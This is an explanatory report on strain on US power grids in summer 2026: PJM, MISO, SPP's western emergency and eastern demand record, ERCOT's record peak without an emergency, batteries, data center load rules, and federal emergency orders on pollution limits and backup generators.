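Smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada spread south over PJM from July 15 to 17. It reduced solar output by blocking sunlight and reduced air conditioning demand by keeping the ground and buildings cooler. Dajewski reports that temperatures were 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecast, largely because of the smoke.

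PJM had forecast a load of 164.1 GW for the evening of July 15, according to McLaughlin, but the actual peak was about 5 GW lower. At the start of the month, load had changed by roughly 2.5 GW per degree, so weather only two degrees cooler than expected could explain the whole error.

PJM has not published how much solar output it lost to smoke. Goggin reports that its solar plants produced a little over 11 GW at the peak on July 2. If smoke caused the full 5 GW drop in demand, it would have had to cut nearly half of that 11 GW to offset the drop. A loss that large across the whole region is unlikely, so smoke probably eased PJM's evening peak overall. Hanson says smoke reduced cooling demand in the mid-Atlantic and solar output where it was thick.

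Smoke may also have helped MISO indirectly. Without it, PJM might have had another 5 GW of demand to serve, nearly as much as it was exporting to MISO. PJM could have covered the difference with demand response or cut the exports. Smoke seems to have given MISO itself little relief on July 15, since MISO's solar output was high and its load exceeded the forecast.

Operators can't count on smoke to relieve the grid. Smoke makes both solar output and demand harder to forecast, and PJM has to schedule plants before it knows which will fall more. On a mild day with little air conditioning, the loss of solar output could easily exceed the drop in demand.

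### How the alerts ended

MISO had scheduled Step 2, the most urgent part of the emergency, to end at 8 p.m. on July 15 and Step 1 to end at 11 p.m. Imports peaked between 8 and 9 p.m., so MISO still depended on neighboring grids after Step 2 was due to end. NMPP Energy marked the event as resolved at 8:58 the next morning.

PJM's first level 1 alert expired at 11:59 p.m. on Wednesday and its second at the same time on Thursday. PJM had issued the second before it knew how much the smoke would cool the region on Thursday, and it did not issue a third. The Hot Weather Alert ended at 11:45 p.m. on Friday, July 17.

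The heat returned to the Midwest later in July. MISO forecast a load of 125.5 GW for Monday, July 27, more than 5 GW above the mid-July peak, and had hot weather alerts in effect through July 29, according to Micek.

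## The Southwest Power Pool's top-level emergency and record demand, July 20–30

On Monday, July 20, 2026, SPP, MISO's neighbor to the west, declared a level 3 emergency, the highest alert that any of these grids reached in July. The emergency covered only SPP's western area, and SPP lowered the alert within an hour. A week later, demand in SPP's much larger eastern area set an all-time record, but SPP did not declare an emergency there. SPP did not order rotating outages on either day.

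### Two areas on two separate grids

SPP expanded into the West on April 1, 2026. According to its *Markets+ Fact Sheet*, this made it the first organization of its kind to operate in both the Eastern and Western Interconnections.

An interconnection is a network in which all the large generators turn in step. The Eastern and Western networks are not in step, so an ordinary power line can't join them. Power can cross only at converter stations, which change alternating current to direct current and back. Together, all the stations along the boundary, from Montana to New Mexico, can carry about 1.3 GW, or about 2 percent of the record load in SPP's eastern area. Other companies control some of the stations.

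SPP therefore balances the two areas separately and issues advisories and alerts for each. When the West is short of power, a spare gas plant in Oklahoma can help only if the converters have spare capacity. Most help has to come from other utilities in the Western Interconnection, and the nearest ones are often dealing with the same heat.

Prices on July 28 show how separate the areas are. At about 4:20 p.m., power cost more than $550 per MWh at the North Hub, a trading point in the East, and about minus $56 at the West Hub, according to S&P Global's *SPP sets all-time peakload record of 58.127 GW* (2026). At a negative price, producers pay to have their power taken. With enough converters, SPP could have moved the West's surplus to the northern plains, bringing the two prices closer. The price at the East's South Hub was only about $140, so lines within the East were congested too.

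Early news reports of the emergency confused the two areas. Reuters reported that record demand threatened to cause blackouts across 14 central states, from North Dakota to Louisiana (McLaughlin, 2026, *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*). That territory is roughly the eastern area, which was under a mild advisory that day. FOX 4's *Regional electric grid operator warns electric partners in five western US states* also gave the number of states as 14 at first, but later corrected it to five: Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico.

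It is also doubtful that record demand explains the emergency. The East's record came a week later. The West may have set a record on July 20, but SPP had run that area for less than four months, so almost any hot July day could have set one.

### July 20 by the clock

By Saturday evening, July 18, SPP had announced Resource Advisories for its East and West areas, according to NMPP Energy's *SPP Declares Resource Advisory for the East Balancing Authority (BA) area* (2026). On Sunday evening it raised the West to a Conservative Operations Advisory, effective at 11 a.m. on Monday. The advisory let SPP order power plants to start before the usual day-ahead market would have scheduled them. SPP considers conditions stable under such an advisory.

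The table shows the West's status on Monday in Central time. The alert times come from *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts* (Montalbano, 2026), an article for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Colorado.

| Time on July 20 | Status of the West |
|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | Conservative Operations Advisory |
| 4:38 p.m. | Level 1 |
| 5:07 p.m. | Level 3 |
| 6:00 p.m. | Level 2 |
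| 6:50 p.m. | Level 1 |
| Shortly before 10 p.m. | Conservative Operations Advisory |

Montalbano labels the last three times as Eastern, but they make sense only as Central, because 6 p.m. Eastern would be seven minutes before SPP declared level 3. Central time also fits the Reuters report that SPP declared level 3 at about 6 p.m. Eastern and lowered the alert a couple of hours later.

Level 3 lasted at most 53 minutes, and the whole emergency lasted a little over five hours. SPP went from level 1 to level 3 in 29 minutes, skipping level 2. Most coal plants need hours to start from cold, so SPP could use only plants already running and resources that could respond quickly, such as reserves, small gas turbines, imports and cuts in customers' electricity use.

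Batteries can also respond that quickly, but most of SPP's are in the southern part of the eastern area. Modo Energy's *SPP July 2026* (2026) estimates that a battery could have earned $21.20 per kilowatt of capacity in July at the West Hub and $9.70 at the South Hub. Batteries profit from price swings within a day, which were widest in the West in real-time trading.

### What caused the shortage

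The Platte River Power Authority, which supplies four cities in northern Colorado, told its customers that SPP had declared the emergency because of widespread high temperatures, more power plant outages, and low wind and solar output across the western area.

According to McLaughlin, several plants had unexpectedly tripped offline. Montalbano, citing the trade publication RTO Insider, reports that one was a 250 MW coal plant that failed as solar output was falling and demand was peaking. SPP's notices don't include the total capacity that failed or how much wind and solar was missing.

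Montalbano puts most of the blame on wind and solar. One piece of evidence is SPP's warning of "potential low output from wind and other variable energy resources" before the peak. But SPP used the same phrase in its weekend advisories for both areas and in its advisory before a winter storm in January. The phrase is standard wording for a risk SPP foresees, so it can't show what happened on the afternoon of July 20.

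Platte River's message is better evidence that wind and solar were low, because it describes conditions during the emergency. The message also lists plant outages, and the only failed plant anyone has described ran on coal. Neither Montalbano's explanation nor one that blames only the coal plant has much support without figures for how much each cause contributed.

Most of the area is on Mountain time, so SPP declared level 3 at 4:07 p.m. in Colorado, more than four hours before sunset. If solar output was already falling sharply, clouds are a more likely reason than the approach of evening. Thunderstorms often build over the Rockies on July afternoons. Operators can plan for sunset to the minute, but clouds may arrive early or cover more solar farms than expected.

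SPP returned to level 1 two and a half hours before the sun set in Denver, at about 8:20 p.m. local time. MISO's shortage five days earlier, by contrast, was worst after sunset.

Montalbano also thinks SPP probably called on Craig Unit 1, a 446 MW coal unit in Colorado that a federal order keeps available. SPP had used it from July 2 to 6, but Montalbano has no confirmation that it ran on July 20.

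### What level 3 involved

SPP's definition of level 3 follows the shared scale but adds that SPP has asked its reserve sharing group for help. Members of such a group pool their reserves so that each can hold less. SPP wrote this definition before the expansion, and reserve sharing may work differently in the West.

On July 20, SPP was using some or all of its reserves to serve customers, according to McLaughlin. This kept the power on but left little or nothing in reserve if a plant failed. SPP told Reuters that it had not needed to order rolling blackouts.

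SPP had gone further during a winter storm in February 2021, when it declared level 3 at 6:15 one morning and began cutting off customers at 6:44.

Households noticed the July emergency mainly through appeals to save power. Platte River asked customers in Estes Park, Fort Collins, Longmont and Loveland to turn up their thermostats and wait until 9 p.m. to use dishwashers, washing machines and dryers. If 9 p.m. was local time, the appeal ended at 10 p.m. Central, just after SPP ended the emergency.

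The Energy Department's order to SPP came too late to help, taking effect about an hour after the emergency had ended. It lists the level 3 and level 2 alerts among the measures already taken.

### The level 2 alert of July 24

SPP may have declared a second emergency in the West that week. Micek (2026) reported, without giving a start date, that SPP ended a level 2 alert there on July 24.

SPP's notices narrow down the time. On the morning of July 22, SPP extended the West's Conservative Operations Advisory and again called conditions stable, according to NMPP Energy's *SPP is Extending Conservative Operations Advisory for the West BA Area* (2026). A similar notice at 1:09 p.m. on July 24 extended the advisory to August 1 and did not mention an emergency (NMPP Energy, *SPP is Extending the Conservative Operations Advisory*, 2026). SPP would hardly have called the area stable during a level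 2 alert, so none can have been in force at that point.

Micek, however, cites a statement SPP made late on July 24 that referred to "widespread high temperatures", the phrase Platte River had used during Monday's emergency. In its 1:09 p.m. notice, SPP had instead warned of uncertain forecasts and seasonal heat. SPP therefore seems to have issued a new message that evening, as it would after ending an alert.

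The level 2 alert most likely began after 1:09 p.m. on July 24 and lasted a few hours. It was separate from Monday's emergency, which had ended on Monday night.

Micek could also have given the wrong date for Monday's level 2 alert. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37 Regarding Specified and Backup Generation Resources* (2026) is weak evidence for this. It mentions only advisories for the West from July 21 to 24, but it also leaves the level 3 alert out of its summary of July 20 and mentions only an advisory, so it could have left out a shorter and milder alert too.

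The table shows the status of both areas over the eleven days.

| Dates | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Conservative Operations Advisory; levels 1, 3, 2 and 1 from 4:38 p.m. | Resource Advisory |
| July 21 | Conservative Operations Advisory | Resource Advisory |
| July 22–23 | Conservative Operations Advisory | None |
| July 24 | Conservative Operations Advisory; probably level 2 for a few hours | None |
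| July 25–30 | Conservative Operations Advisory | Resource Advisory |

SPP later extended the West's advisory to August 6, the American Public Power Association (2026) reported. That kept the area under the last warning before the emergency levels for more than two weeks. The area had also been under a milder Resource Advisory for part of April, within weeks of joining SPP.

### Record demand in the East

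Load in SPP's eastern area peaked at a record 58.127 GW at 4:47 p.m. on Monday, July 27, surpassing the previous record of 56.184 GW on August 21, 2023. SPP spokesman Seth Blomeley said there were no significant issues during the peak, according to S&P Global.

The East was under only a Resource Advisory. SPP had first announced the advisory for the afternoon of July 25, then extended it through 7 p.m. on July 30. SPP cited high loads, uncertain forecasts and severe heat.

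On July 27, the population-weighted temperature across SPP's territory averaged 89.1°F over the day and night. That was the highest daily average since August 24, 2023, and 8 degrees above the average for July 1 to 26. MISO, SPP's eastern neighbor, also had hot weather alerts in effect, so SPP could expect less help from it than on a cooler day.

News reports and official data give several figures for the peak.

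| Figure for July 27 | GW |
|---|---|
| SPP's forecast | 58.53 |
| Peak at 4:47 p.m., confirmed by SPP the next day | 58.127 |
| Hourly figure for 5 p.m., US Energy Information Administration | 57.9 |
| Reading on SPP's website for 4:50 p.m. | 56.553 |

The first two figures differ because load was 0.4 GW below the forecast. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (Mey, 2026) gives the administration's figure, which comes from hourly data. An hourly figure is normally a little lower than the highest load within the hour, so the administration's figure is consistent with SPP's 58.127 GW.

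The 56.553 GW reading that Micek reported on the day is inconsistent with the peak. It was 1.6 GW lower only three minutes later, and load could not have fallen that fast without a large blackout. The reading was probably incomplete, or SPP's website measured load differently.

This reading also seems to have caused an error about the size of the record. S&P Global reported that the new peak beat the old one by 369 MW, exactly the difference between 56.553 and 56.184 GW. The confirmed peak beat the old one by 1,943 MW, or 3.5 percent.

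### How the East met the record

Solar power supplied more than 2.1 GW during the recent peak hour, up from 130 MW at the 2023 record, according to Mike Pickens, an analyst at S&P Global. That increase of about 2 GW covered the 1.9 GW growth in peak load, so wind, coal, gas, nuclear and hydropower together had to supply about 56 GW at both peaks.

The comparison covers only the late afternoon, before solar output fades. Blomeley's statement was about the peak, but SPP did not move the East to an emergency level that evening either.

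Power was more expensive in the northern part of the area. Day-ahead power for the daytime and evening hours of July 27 cost $115 per MWh at the North Hub and $48 at the South Hub. Overnight power at the North Hub cost $199, the highest price in six months. Power is usually cheaper at night, so traders apparently expected supply in the north to be tightest after dark.

This gap between north and south was unusual. Until then, July daytime prices had averaged about $69 at the North Hub and $74 at the South Hub, according to Micek. A single status for the whole eastern area can hide a local shortage like this one, much as PJM's regional reserves did not show the problems around Washington.

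### Why the emergency and the record came apart

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) had its worst emergency of July in an area where record demand would have meant little. A week later, SPP served truly record-high demand with only an advisory in effect.

The East is much larger. A 250 MW plant equals about 0.4 percent of its record load, and because the East stretches from North Dakota to Louisiana, it can usually draw on plants where the weather is milder. The West has far fewer plants to cover a loss, so losing a plant that size uses up more of its reserve.

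In the East, load was slightly lower than SPP had forecast, and solar output was high at the peak. In the West, plants failed while wind and solar output were low. SPP had warned of all these risks on Sunday, but it could not know how many would occur in the same hour.

Before the summer, SPP had projected enough generation across its 17 states, according to OK Energy Today's *Grid readies for summer power demand* (2026). The projection was right for the East on July 27 but less useful for the West, because spare plants in the East could do little to help Colorado on July 20.

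SPP has since proposed temporary rules for the West on resource adequacy, or how much supply utilities must secure in advance. Howland (2026) reported in *SPP’s ‘stop-gap’ resource adequacy plan for Western balancing area panned at FERC* that SPP's own market monitor wants federal regulators to reject the plan, partly because it would stifle markets. The Western Area Power Administration, which sells power from federal dams, objects to parts of it.

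More capacity would have eased the July 20 emergency, whatever caused the failures. But its speed suggests that the West also needs more resources that can respond within half an hour, which a rule about total capacity does not guarantee.

### Data center load in the two areas

SPP's July notices do not mention data centers as a cause of the strain or give figures for their load. The federal order of July 26 mentions data centers only as places with backup generators. Storrow described them as a small but growing part of SPP's demand, without separating East from West.

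On June 18, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six grid operators to explain how they planned to secure enough supply for new large loads (Runge and Czepiel, 2026, *Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads*). SPP filed its answer on July 20, the day of the emergency. The *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) from MRO, the reliability body for much of the central US, lists large load growth as an emerging risk.

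The two records in the East allow a rough estimate of demand growth. Both came during exceptionally hot spells, and the earlier one was set three days before the last time it had been as hot as it was on July 27. If the weather was about the same on both record days, demand grew by about 1.9 GW in three years from all causes, including new homes, factories, oil fields and data centers. Data centers alone could have added more than that only if other demand fell.

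SPP forecast that load would rise 6 percent, or more than 3 GW, from Sunday, July 26, to the record on Monday. That one-day increase, due to heat and the start of the working week, was larger than all growth since 2023. Without that growth, however, July 27 would probably not have been a record.

No such comparison is possible for the West, because SPP had not run the area in any earlier summer. Heat, plant failures and weak wind and solar are enough to explain the emergency, and there is no evidence that new data centers contributed. Even a few data centers could matter in the West, though, because a single large one can use 250 MW, as much as the failed coal plant produced.

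## Texas's record demand without an emergency

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, set a demand record of 91.3 GW on July 22, 2026, five days before SPP set its own. ERCOT declared no emergency and did not ask the public to save power. It could not have relied on neighboring grids as MISO did, because only a few small converter stations link its grid to the rest of the country.

### The records

Load peaked at 87.4 GW on Tuesday, July 21, and at 91.3 GW on Wednesday, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). These are momentary readings, whereas ERCOT compares records by hourly average. Its preliminary average for 5 to 6 p.m. on July 22 is 91,134 MW (ERCOT, 2026), which is 5.6 GW above the previous record of 85,508 MW, set on August 10, 2023.

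ERCOT had planned for slightly more demand. In early June it forecast a summer peak of about 92.2 GW because it expected hotter weather and "significant load growth", according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). PJM's demand on July 2, by contrast, was far above its main forecast. In its July outlook, ERCOT (2026) put the risk of an energy emergency below 1 percent even in the riskiest hour, between 8 and 9 p.m.

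ERCOT issued only two notices in July, and neither concerned a shortage. One was about a solar storm that disturbed the earth's magnetic field, and the other was about a scheduling calculation that did not finish on time. ERCOT also ordered 22 generating units to run at various times, mostly to make sure it had enough capacity. It uses such orders routinely, and used them slightly less in July than in June.

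The evidence for August is less direct. As of August 26, ERCOT had issued no conservation appeals that summer, according to Heatmap News' *The Texas Grid Has Had a Boring Summer Thanks to Batteries* (2026). It had issued six between August 24 and 30, 2023. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026), published on September 3, reviewed August's record demand and mentioned no emergency.

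### How Texas met the July 22 peak

The table covers the day in Central time. Most of the figures come from Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*, and the fuel shares at the peak come from Mey.

| Time on July 22 | State of the grid |
|---|---|
| Just after noon | Load passes Tuesday's record |
| 5 to 6 p.m. | Load peaks; gas supplies 48 percent and solar 32 percent |
| About 8 p.m. | Net load peaks at a record 75.7 GW; gas supplies about 55 percent |
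| About 10 p.m. | Battery output falls off and prices start to rise |

At the peak, gas was supplying about 44 GW and solar about 29 GW. Solar had supplied nearly 10 GW at the 2023 peak, so its output grew by 19 GW while peak load grew by less than 6 GW. Sources other than solar therefore had to supply about 62 GW, down from about 75 GW in 2023. There was so much power that batteries were still charging on balance when load set its record.

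The evening was harder. Net load cannot have been above 62 GW when demand peaked, so it rose by at least 13 GW in about two hours as the sun went down. Wind was very weak. Batteries switched from charging to discharging, and their output reached 11,980 MW that day, a record at the time. If that maximum came near 8 p.m., batteries covered most of the increase and about a sixth of net load. Grid Status ranks batteries as the second-largest source at that hour, after gas and ahead of coal.

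Texas had almost 21.2 GW of battery capacity, the most power its batteries can deliver at once, at the end of June, up from 1.3 GW at the end of 2021. The batteries stored about 25 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on most days of the summer, according to Modo Energy's *ERCOT*, an analysis of price spikes in August. That is enough for a little over an hour at full output, or about two hours at 12 GW. Battery owners therefore have to choose which part of the evening to cover, and gas plants supply most of the electricity for the rest of the night.

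### Prices in Texas, PJM and MISO

Power was far cheaper in Texas on its record day than in PJM or MISO during their emergencies.

| Grid and day | Type of price | Dollars per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, July 22 | Day-ahead, average of peak hours | 75.98 |
| PJM, July 2 | Day-ahead, average of peak hours | 479.27 |
| MISO, mid-July | Day-ahead, evening peak hour | 800–900 |
| ERCOT, July 22 | Real-time, highest | 378 |
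| PJM, early July | Real-time, highest | Above 2,000 |

The PJM day-ahead price that Micek reported was more than six times the Texas price. MISO's figure covers a single hour, so it overstates the gap.

Texas used to have much higher power prices when demand peaked. Real-time power cost nearly $2,400 per MWh in the peak hour of August 2023, but less than $30 in the peak hour of July 2026. On August 20, 2024, another day of very high demand, the price reached the market's cap of $5,000.

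Cheap natural gas helped keep power prices down a little. Gas near Houston cost about $2.49 per million British thermal units (BTU) on July 22, compared with a five-year average of $3.63 for that date. A gas plant burns roughly 7 to 10 million BTU to produce a megawatt-hour, so the difference lowers its costs by around $10 per megawatt-hour. Prices in the thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour come from scarce supply, which Texas did not have at 6 p.m.

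Doug Lewin, who works on Texas energy markets for Google, wrote on July 30 that PJM had declared an emergency near its record demand, while Texas had passed its old record seven times in a month with "No emergencies, not even close." He credited solar, Utility Dive reported. Solar explains the afternoon well, but by 8 p.m. Texas depended mainly on gas and batteries. Google also has an interest in the argument, since it builds data centers and wants grids to accept them. Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, disagrees that any one resource is "saving the day" and credits the mix, according to Axios' *The grid's climate stress test*.

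### The tight evenings of August

The Texas grid was under more strain on two evenings in late August, although load was no higher than on July 22. Modo Energy attributes this to plant outages, weak wind and batteries that ran low too early.

| | August 23 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average evening outages at gas, coal and other thermal plants (GW) | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| Average evening wind output (GW) | 9.8 | 5.8 |
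| Time of highest battery output | 7:50 p.m. | 8:05 p.m. |
| Time of highest price | 9:00 p.m. | 10:15 p.m. |
| Highest real-time price per MWh | $561 | $781 |

ERCOT expected August outages to exceed 8.5 GW only about one time in ten. On August 23 they reached 11.0 GW, within 700 MW of the worst case it models. Wind was producing 8.6 GW at 8 p.m., compared with the 14.8 GW forecast the previous day. Batteries set another record that evening with 13,256 MW.

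On the morning of August 26, congested lines in South Texas raised prices there, and battery owners sold 9.9 GWh before noon, about four times the usual amount. Midday power then cost more than twice as much as usual, so many owners did not recharge. They were responding to prices, as the market is designed to encourage, but Texas had less stored energy when net load peaked that evening.

ERCOT's last summer emergency also did not fall on the day of peak demand. On September 6, 2023, four weeks after that year's record, ERCOT declared a level 2 emergency but did not order blackouts. ERCOT officials cited high temperatures, high demand, low wind, fading solar output and a transmission limit that kept power from leaving South Texas, according to *What prompted the September 6th energy emergency?* (2023), a report by the Houston television station KPRC 2. Texas has added much more storage since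 then, but the outages, weak wind and congestion of August 2026 were similar. Getting through a record day without an emergency is therefore weak evidence that Texas could handle a worse combination of these conditions on an ordinary hot day.

### What the weekly average shows

The average over a whole week is a better guide than the peak to steady load, such as that of data centers.

Load averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week ending August 22, 10 percent more than in the highest week of summer 2025. The weekly average beat the old record, set in 2023, in each of the six weeks ending July 25 through August 29. The table's 2025 peak comes from ERCOT (2025).

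| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hourly load (GW) | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.1 |
| Highest weekly average (GW) | 70.0 | About 67.7 | 74.5 |
| Weekly average as a share of the peak | 82% | 81% | 82% |

Between 2025 and 2026, average weekly demand grew by almost 7 GW and peak demand by 7.5 GW. One would expect such similar increases from new load that runs steadily day and night.

But weather skews the comparison with 2025. Woodfin and Collins (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* that mild weather had helped keep that summer's daytime hours uneventful. August 2026 was the third-warmest August on record in both Dallas and Houston, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review* (2026), and Dallas was 4.1°F warmer than normal. Hot nights keep air conditioners running, which raises average weekly demand too. Mey attributes the high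 demand to sustained heat.

The hotter summer of 2023 is a fairer comparison. Since then, the weekly average has grown by 4.5 GW and the peak by 5.6 GW. Constant new load would have raised both by the same amount, so some of the growth probably came from air conditioning and other uses that peak in the afternoon.

Demand growth without unusual heat was clearest in June. Demand was higher than in earlier years at all hours of the day, although temperatures were not exceptional, according to Energy GPS's *ERCOT Battery-Adjusted Net Load* (2026). ERCOT (2026) reported that generation that month was 4.7 percent higher than a year earlier, which works out to an average of 2.9 GW more. The increase in May was only 1.6 percent, so June may overstate the trend.

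### How much of the growth came from data centers

ERCOT has a direct but incomplete measure of demand from large new customers. By July it had approved 9,456 MW of large loads to draw power, and those already operating had individual peaks totaling 4,370 MW that month. The sites did not all peak at once, so their combined use at any one moment was lower. The total includes cryptocurrency mines and may leave out older or smaller data centers.

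Even if all 4.4 GW had arrived since 2023 and had been running at the peak, it would not account for the whole 5.6 GW increase. Michael Pickens of S&P Global sees the strongest demand growth in western Texas, from data centers and oil and gas production. Campbell Faulkner, a commodity broker, also cites population growth.

Grid Status compared load in each part of Texas at similar temperatures in different years. It found growth in the West region, which is small enough that a single project, OpenAI's partly opened Stargate data center in Abilene, stands out. In the South Central region, load had grown by several thousand megawatts. The comparison removes much of the effect of heat, but it does not show how much of the growth came from data centers rather than new homes and factories.

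Large customers in Texas can lower their transmission charges by using little power at each summer month's peak, so many cut back on days that seem likely to set a record. After demand on July 22 reached a peak that was hard to beat, they had less reason to cut back for the rest of the month. Part of the high load in late July may therefore have come from existing customers who stopped cutting back.

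Since December 2025, ERCOT has left battery charging out of its published load, so the new figures slightly understate how much power the grid delivered. With charging included, demand was higher on July 30 than on July 22, according to Grid Status.

### The pause on new data centers

On August 3, twelve days after the record, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid. No project can move forward until the audit is complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth reported that three days later, the governor's office described the order as a pause on each pending request until that project passes. News reports call it a moratorium. Data centers already running could keep drawing power, so the pause does not explain why August passed without an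 emergency.

Abbott said that ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW of new load, over five times the record peak, and that about 90 percent came from data centers. Experts told Utility Dive that many of these requests are probably speculative or duplicates, so the total is a better measure of developers' ambitions than of the grid's future load. ERCOT's own forecasts differ widely. It told state lawmakers to expect about 175 GW by 2032, while its long-term forecast reaches 154 GW by 2035.

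The audit goes well beyond reliability. Developers must report their expected power use and any generation of their own, along with their water supply, public subsidies, owners and noise controls. An earlier order, issued June 10, required data centers to pay for the electric infrastructure they need, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm.

ERCOT is studying about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more in the first group under its new connection process. It also planned to review the community impact of sites as small as 25 MW. The pause has held up 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that needed only ERCOT's final approval and were due to come online later in 2026. They would draw 6.6 GW after about five years, which is more than the growth in peak load since 2023.

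ERCOT aimed to file its audit report by December 10. In early December it was still asking developers for permission to publish their answers, according to KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

### Rules for data centers already on the grid

On July 9, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a rule requiring large computing sites to stay connected, or "ride through," when voltage or frequency briefly changes. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) explains this requirement. Axios incorrectly described it as a requirement to disconnect in a controlled way.

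Data centers often protect their equipment by switching to their own power when voltage dips slightly. These switches can cause the sudden losses of load that worry grid operators. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT had told the commission of 28 events since the beginning of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing load dropped off.

The rule, as given in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), requires a site to stay connected for at least two seconds if voltage falls to between 80 and 90 percent of normal, and for at least half a second if it falls to between 50 and 80 percent. Once voltage recovers, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier power use. A site that fails must find and correct the cause, and ERCOT can disconnect the site if it poses an imminent risk.

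The rule took effect on August 1, after the July record. It exempts sites that were already running or had approval to draw power by November 14, 2025, as well as some with signed and funded connection agreements. The rule will therefore do more to limit future risk than to change how existing data centers behave.

Industry groups argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers. The commission's staff replied that the commission can delegate that authority. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, also objected that using batteries to comply would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt.

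Texas has a separate law for shortages that last hours. Senate Bill 6 of 2025 lets ERCOT disconnect data centers in a grid emergency. In one of the first major tests of the law, the commission ruled on July 23 that a data center planned beside a power plant must be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes, Utility Dive reported. The developer objected that this data center and another on the site would together use about 525 MW, roughly twice the plant's capacity. The commission rejected the objection and barred the data center from earning demand response payments tied to the arrangement.

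## Data centers on backup generators

Large data centers keep generators on site, mostly diesel, in case grid power fails. In the summer of 2026, federal emergency orders let PJM and SPP make data centers switch to those generators so that households could stay on the grid. PJM warned large users on July 2 and 3 that it might do this, but it did not. The summer's largest switch to backup power came on July 22, when data centers in northern Virginia left the grid on their own after a power line failed.

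### What section 202(c) allows

The legal authority for the orders comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* traces this emergency power to 1935 and describes it as broad enough to let the government require almost any temporary change in how the US electricity system operates. Congress transferred the power to the Energy Department when it created the department in 1977.

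The energy secretary must find that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, power plants or lines. The secretary can then order whatever generation, delivery or transmission of power he thinks will best meet the emergency. If an order may conflict with an environmental law, it can apply only for the hours necessary and must keep environmental harm as small as practicable.

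Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the section in several ways in 2026. Some of his orders kept particular power plants available for about three months at a time. One covered two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania from May 25 to August 22, and the Department of Energy renewed it until November 20. Another let PJM run a unit at the Wagner plant in Maryland from May 22 to August 19.

The heat wave orders were much shorter and gave the operators two other powers, to run plants beyond their pollution limits and to move data centers and other large users to backup generators. The table lists the orders, based on the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) and its companion pages.

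| Order | Grid | In force | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 202-26-23 | PJM | May 18–20 | Backup generators |
| Order 202-26-32 | PJM | June 30–July 3, extended to July 6 | Pollution limits |
| Order 202-26-33 | PJM | June 30–July 3, extended to July 7 | Backup generators |
| Order 202-26-35 | PJM | July 14–21 | Both |
| Order 202-26-36 | SPP | July 20–21 | Both |
| Order 202-26-37 | SPP | July 26–August 3 | Both |
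| Order 202-26-41 | PJM | September 1–8 | Both |

The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a policy group critical of backup generator orders, notes that the department had never issued one for PJM before 2026. Wright wrote to grid operators about the idea on January 22, as a winter storm approached. PJM received its first such order four days later but did not use that one either.

The May order shows that PJM can need this power on days of moderate demand. Load peaked at only 136.2 GW on May 19, but many plants and lines were out for spring maintenance. Dajewski told PJM's operating committee that PJM would have had to use the order if a large plant or line serving the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas had failed. PJM's Christopher Pilong told a federal conference in October that data centers' steady demand adds to this problem in the maintenance seasons, according to PJM Inside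 Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026).

### Plants that exceeded their pollution limits

PJM made heavy use of its power to run plants beyond their limits. An air permit may cap a plant's emissions, running hours or the fuel it burns. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026) let PJM run listed plants past such caps when it needed them for reliability. PJM expected the plants to exceed limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and wastewater, among others.

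Dajewski reported how much PJM used the order in the first heat wave.

| | Covered by the order | Ran above permit limits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 51 | 17 |
| Generating units | 594 | 94 |
| Capacity (GW) | About 20.4 | About 3.25 |

The 94 units ran above their limits for 1,107 hours in total, an average of about 12 hours each. Most of the units on the list either stayed within their permits or did not run. The figures come from the plants' owners and do not include the amount of extra pollution, which could differ greatly between a small gas turbine and a large coal unit.

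The order also lets a plant produce more pollution over the whole year than its permit would otherwise allow. Many permits set limits for any period of 30 days or 12 months, so a plant that runs more in a hot week would normally have to run less afterward. Under the order, the emissions, hours and fuel of those days don't count toward these limits.

### How PJM would move a data center off the grid

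A data center that switches to its own generators helps the grid by no longer drawing power from it, even if the generators send no power out. This reduces demand on the grid as much as cutting off a neighborhood that uses the same amount of electricity, but the data center's computers keep running.

Utilities and PJM began working out a procedure during the January storm, and PJM's members approved it on June 24, less than a week before the first heat wave. Dajewski (2026), in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations*, sets out the order of steps:

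1. PJM calls on demand response and can appeal to the public to save power and order every plant to full output.
2. PJM issues an Emergency Use of Backup Generators Warning.
3. PJM issues an Emergency Use of Backup Generators Action, together with a warning that rotating outages may follow.
4. Utilities lower the voltage.
5. Utilities begin rotating outages.

After the Warning, PJM and the utilities work out how much load in each area could move to backup generation, the American Public Power Association reported. Large users don't have to switch to their generators until PJM issues the Action, and then they have 15 minutes. PJM assigns each utility a share of the cut in megawatts, much as it would for rotating outages, starting with the areas that are short of power.

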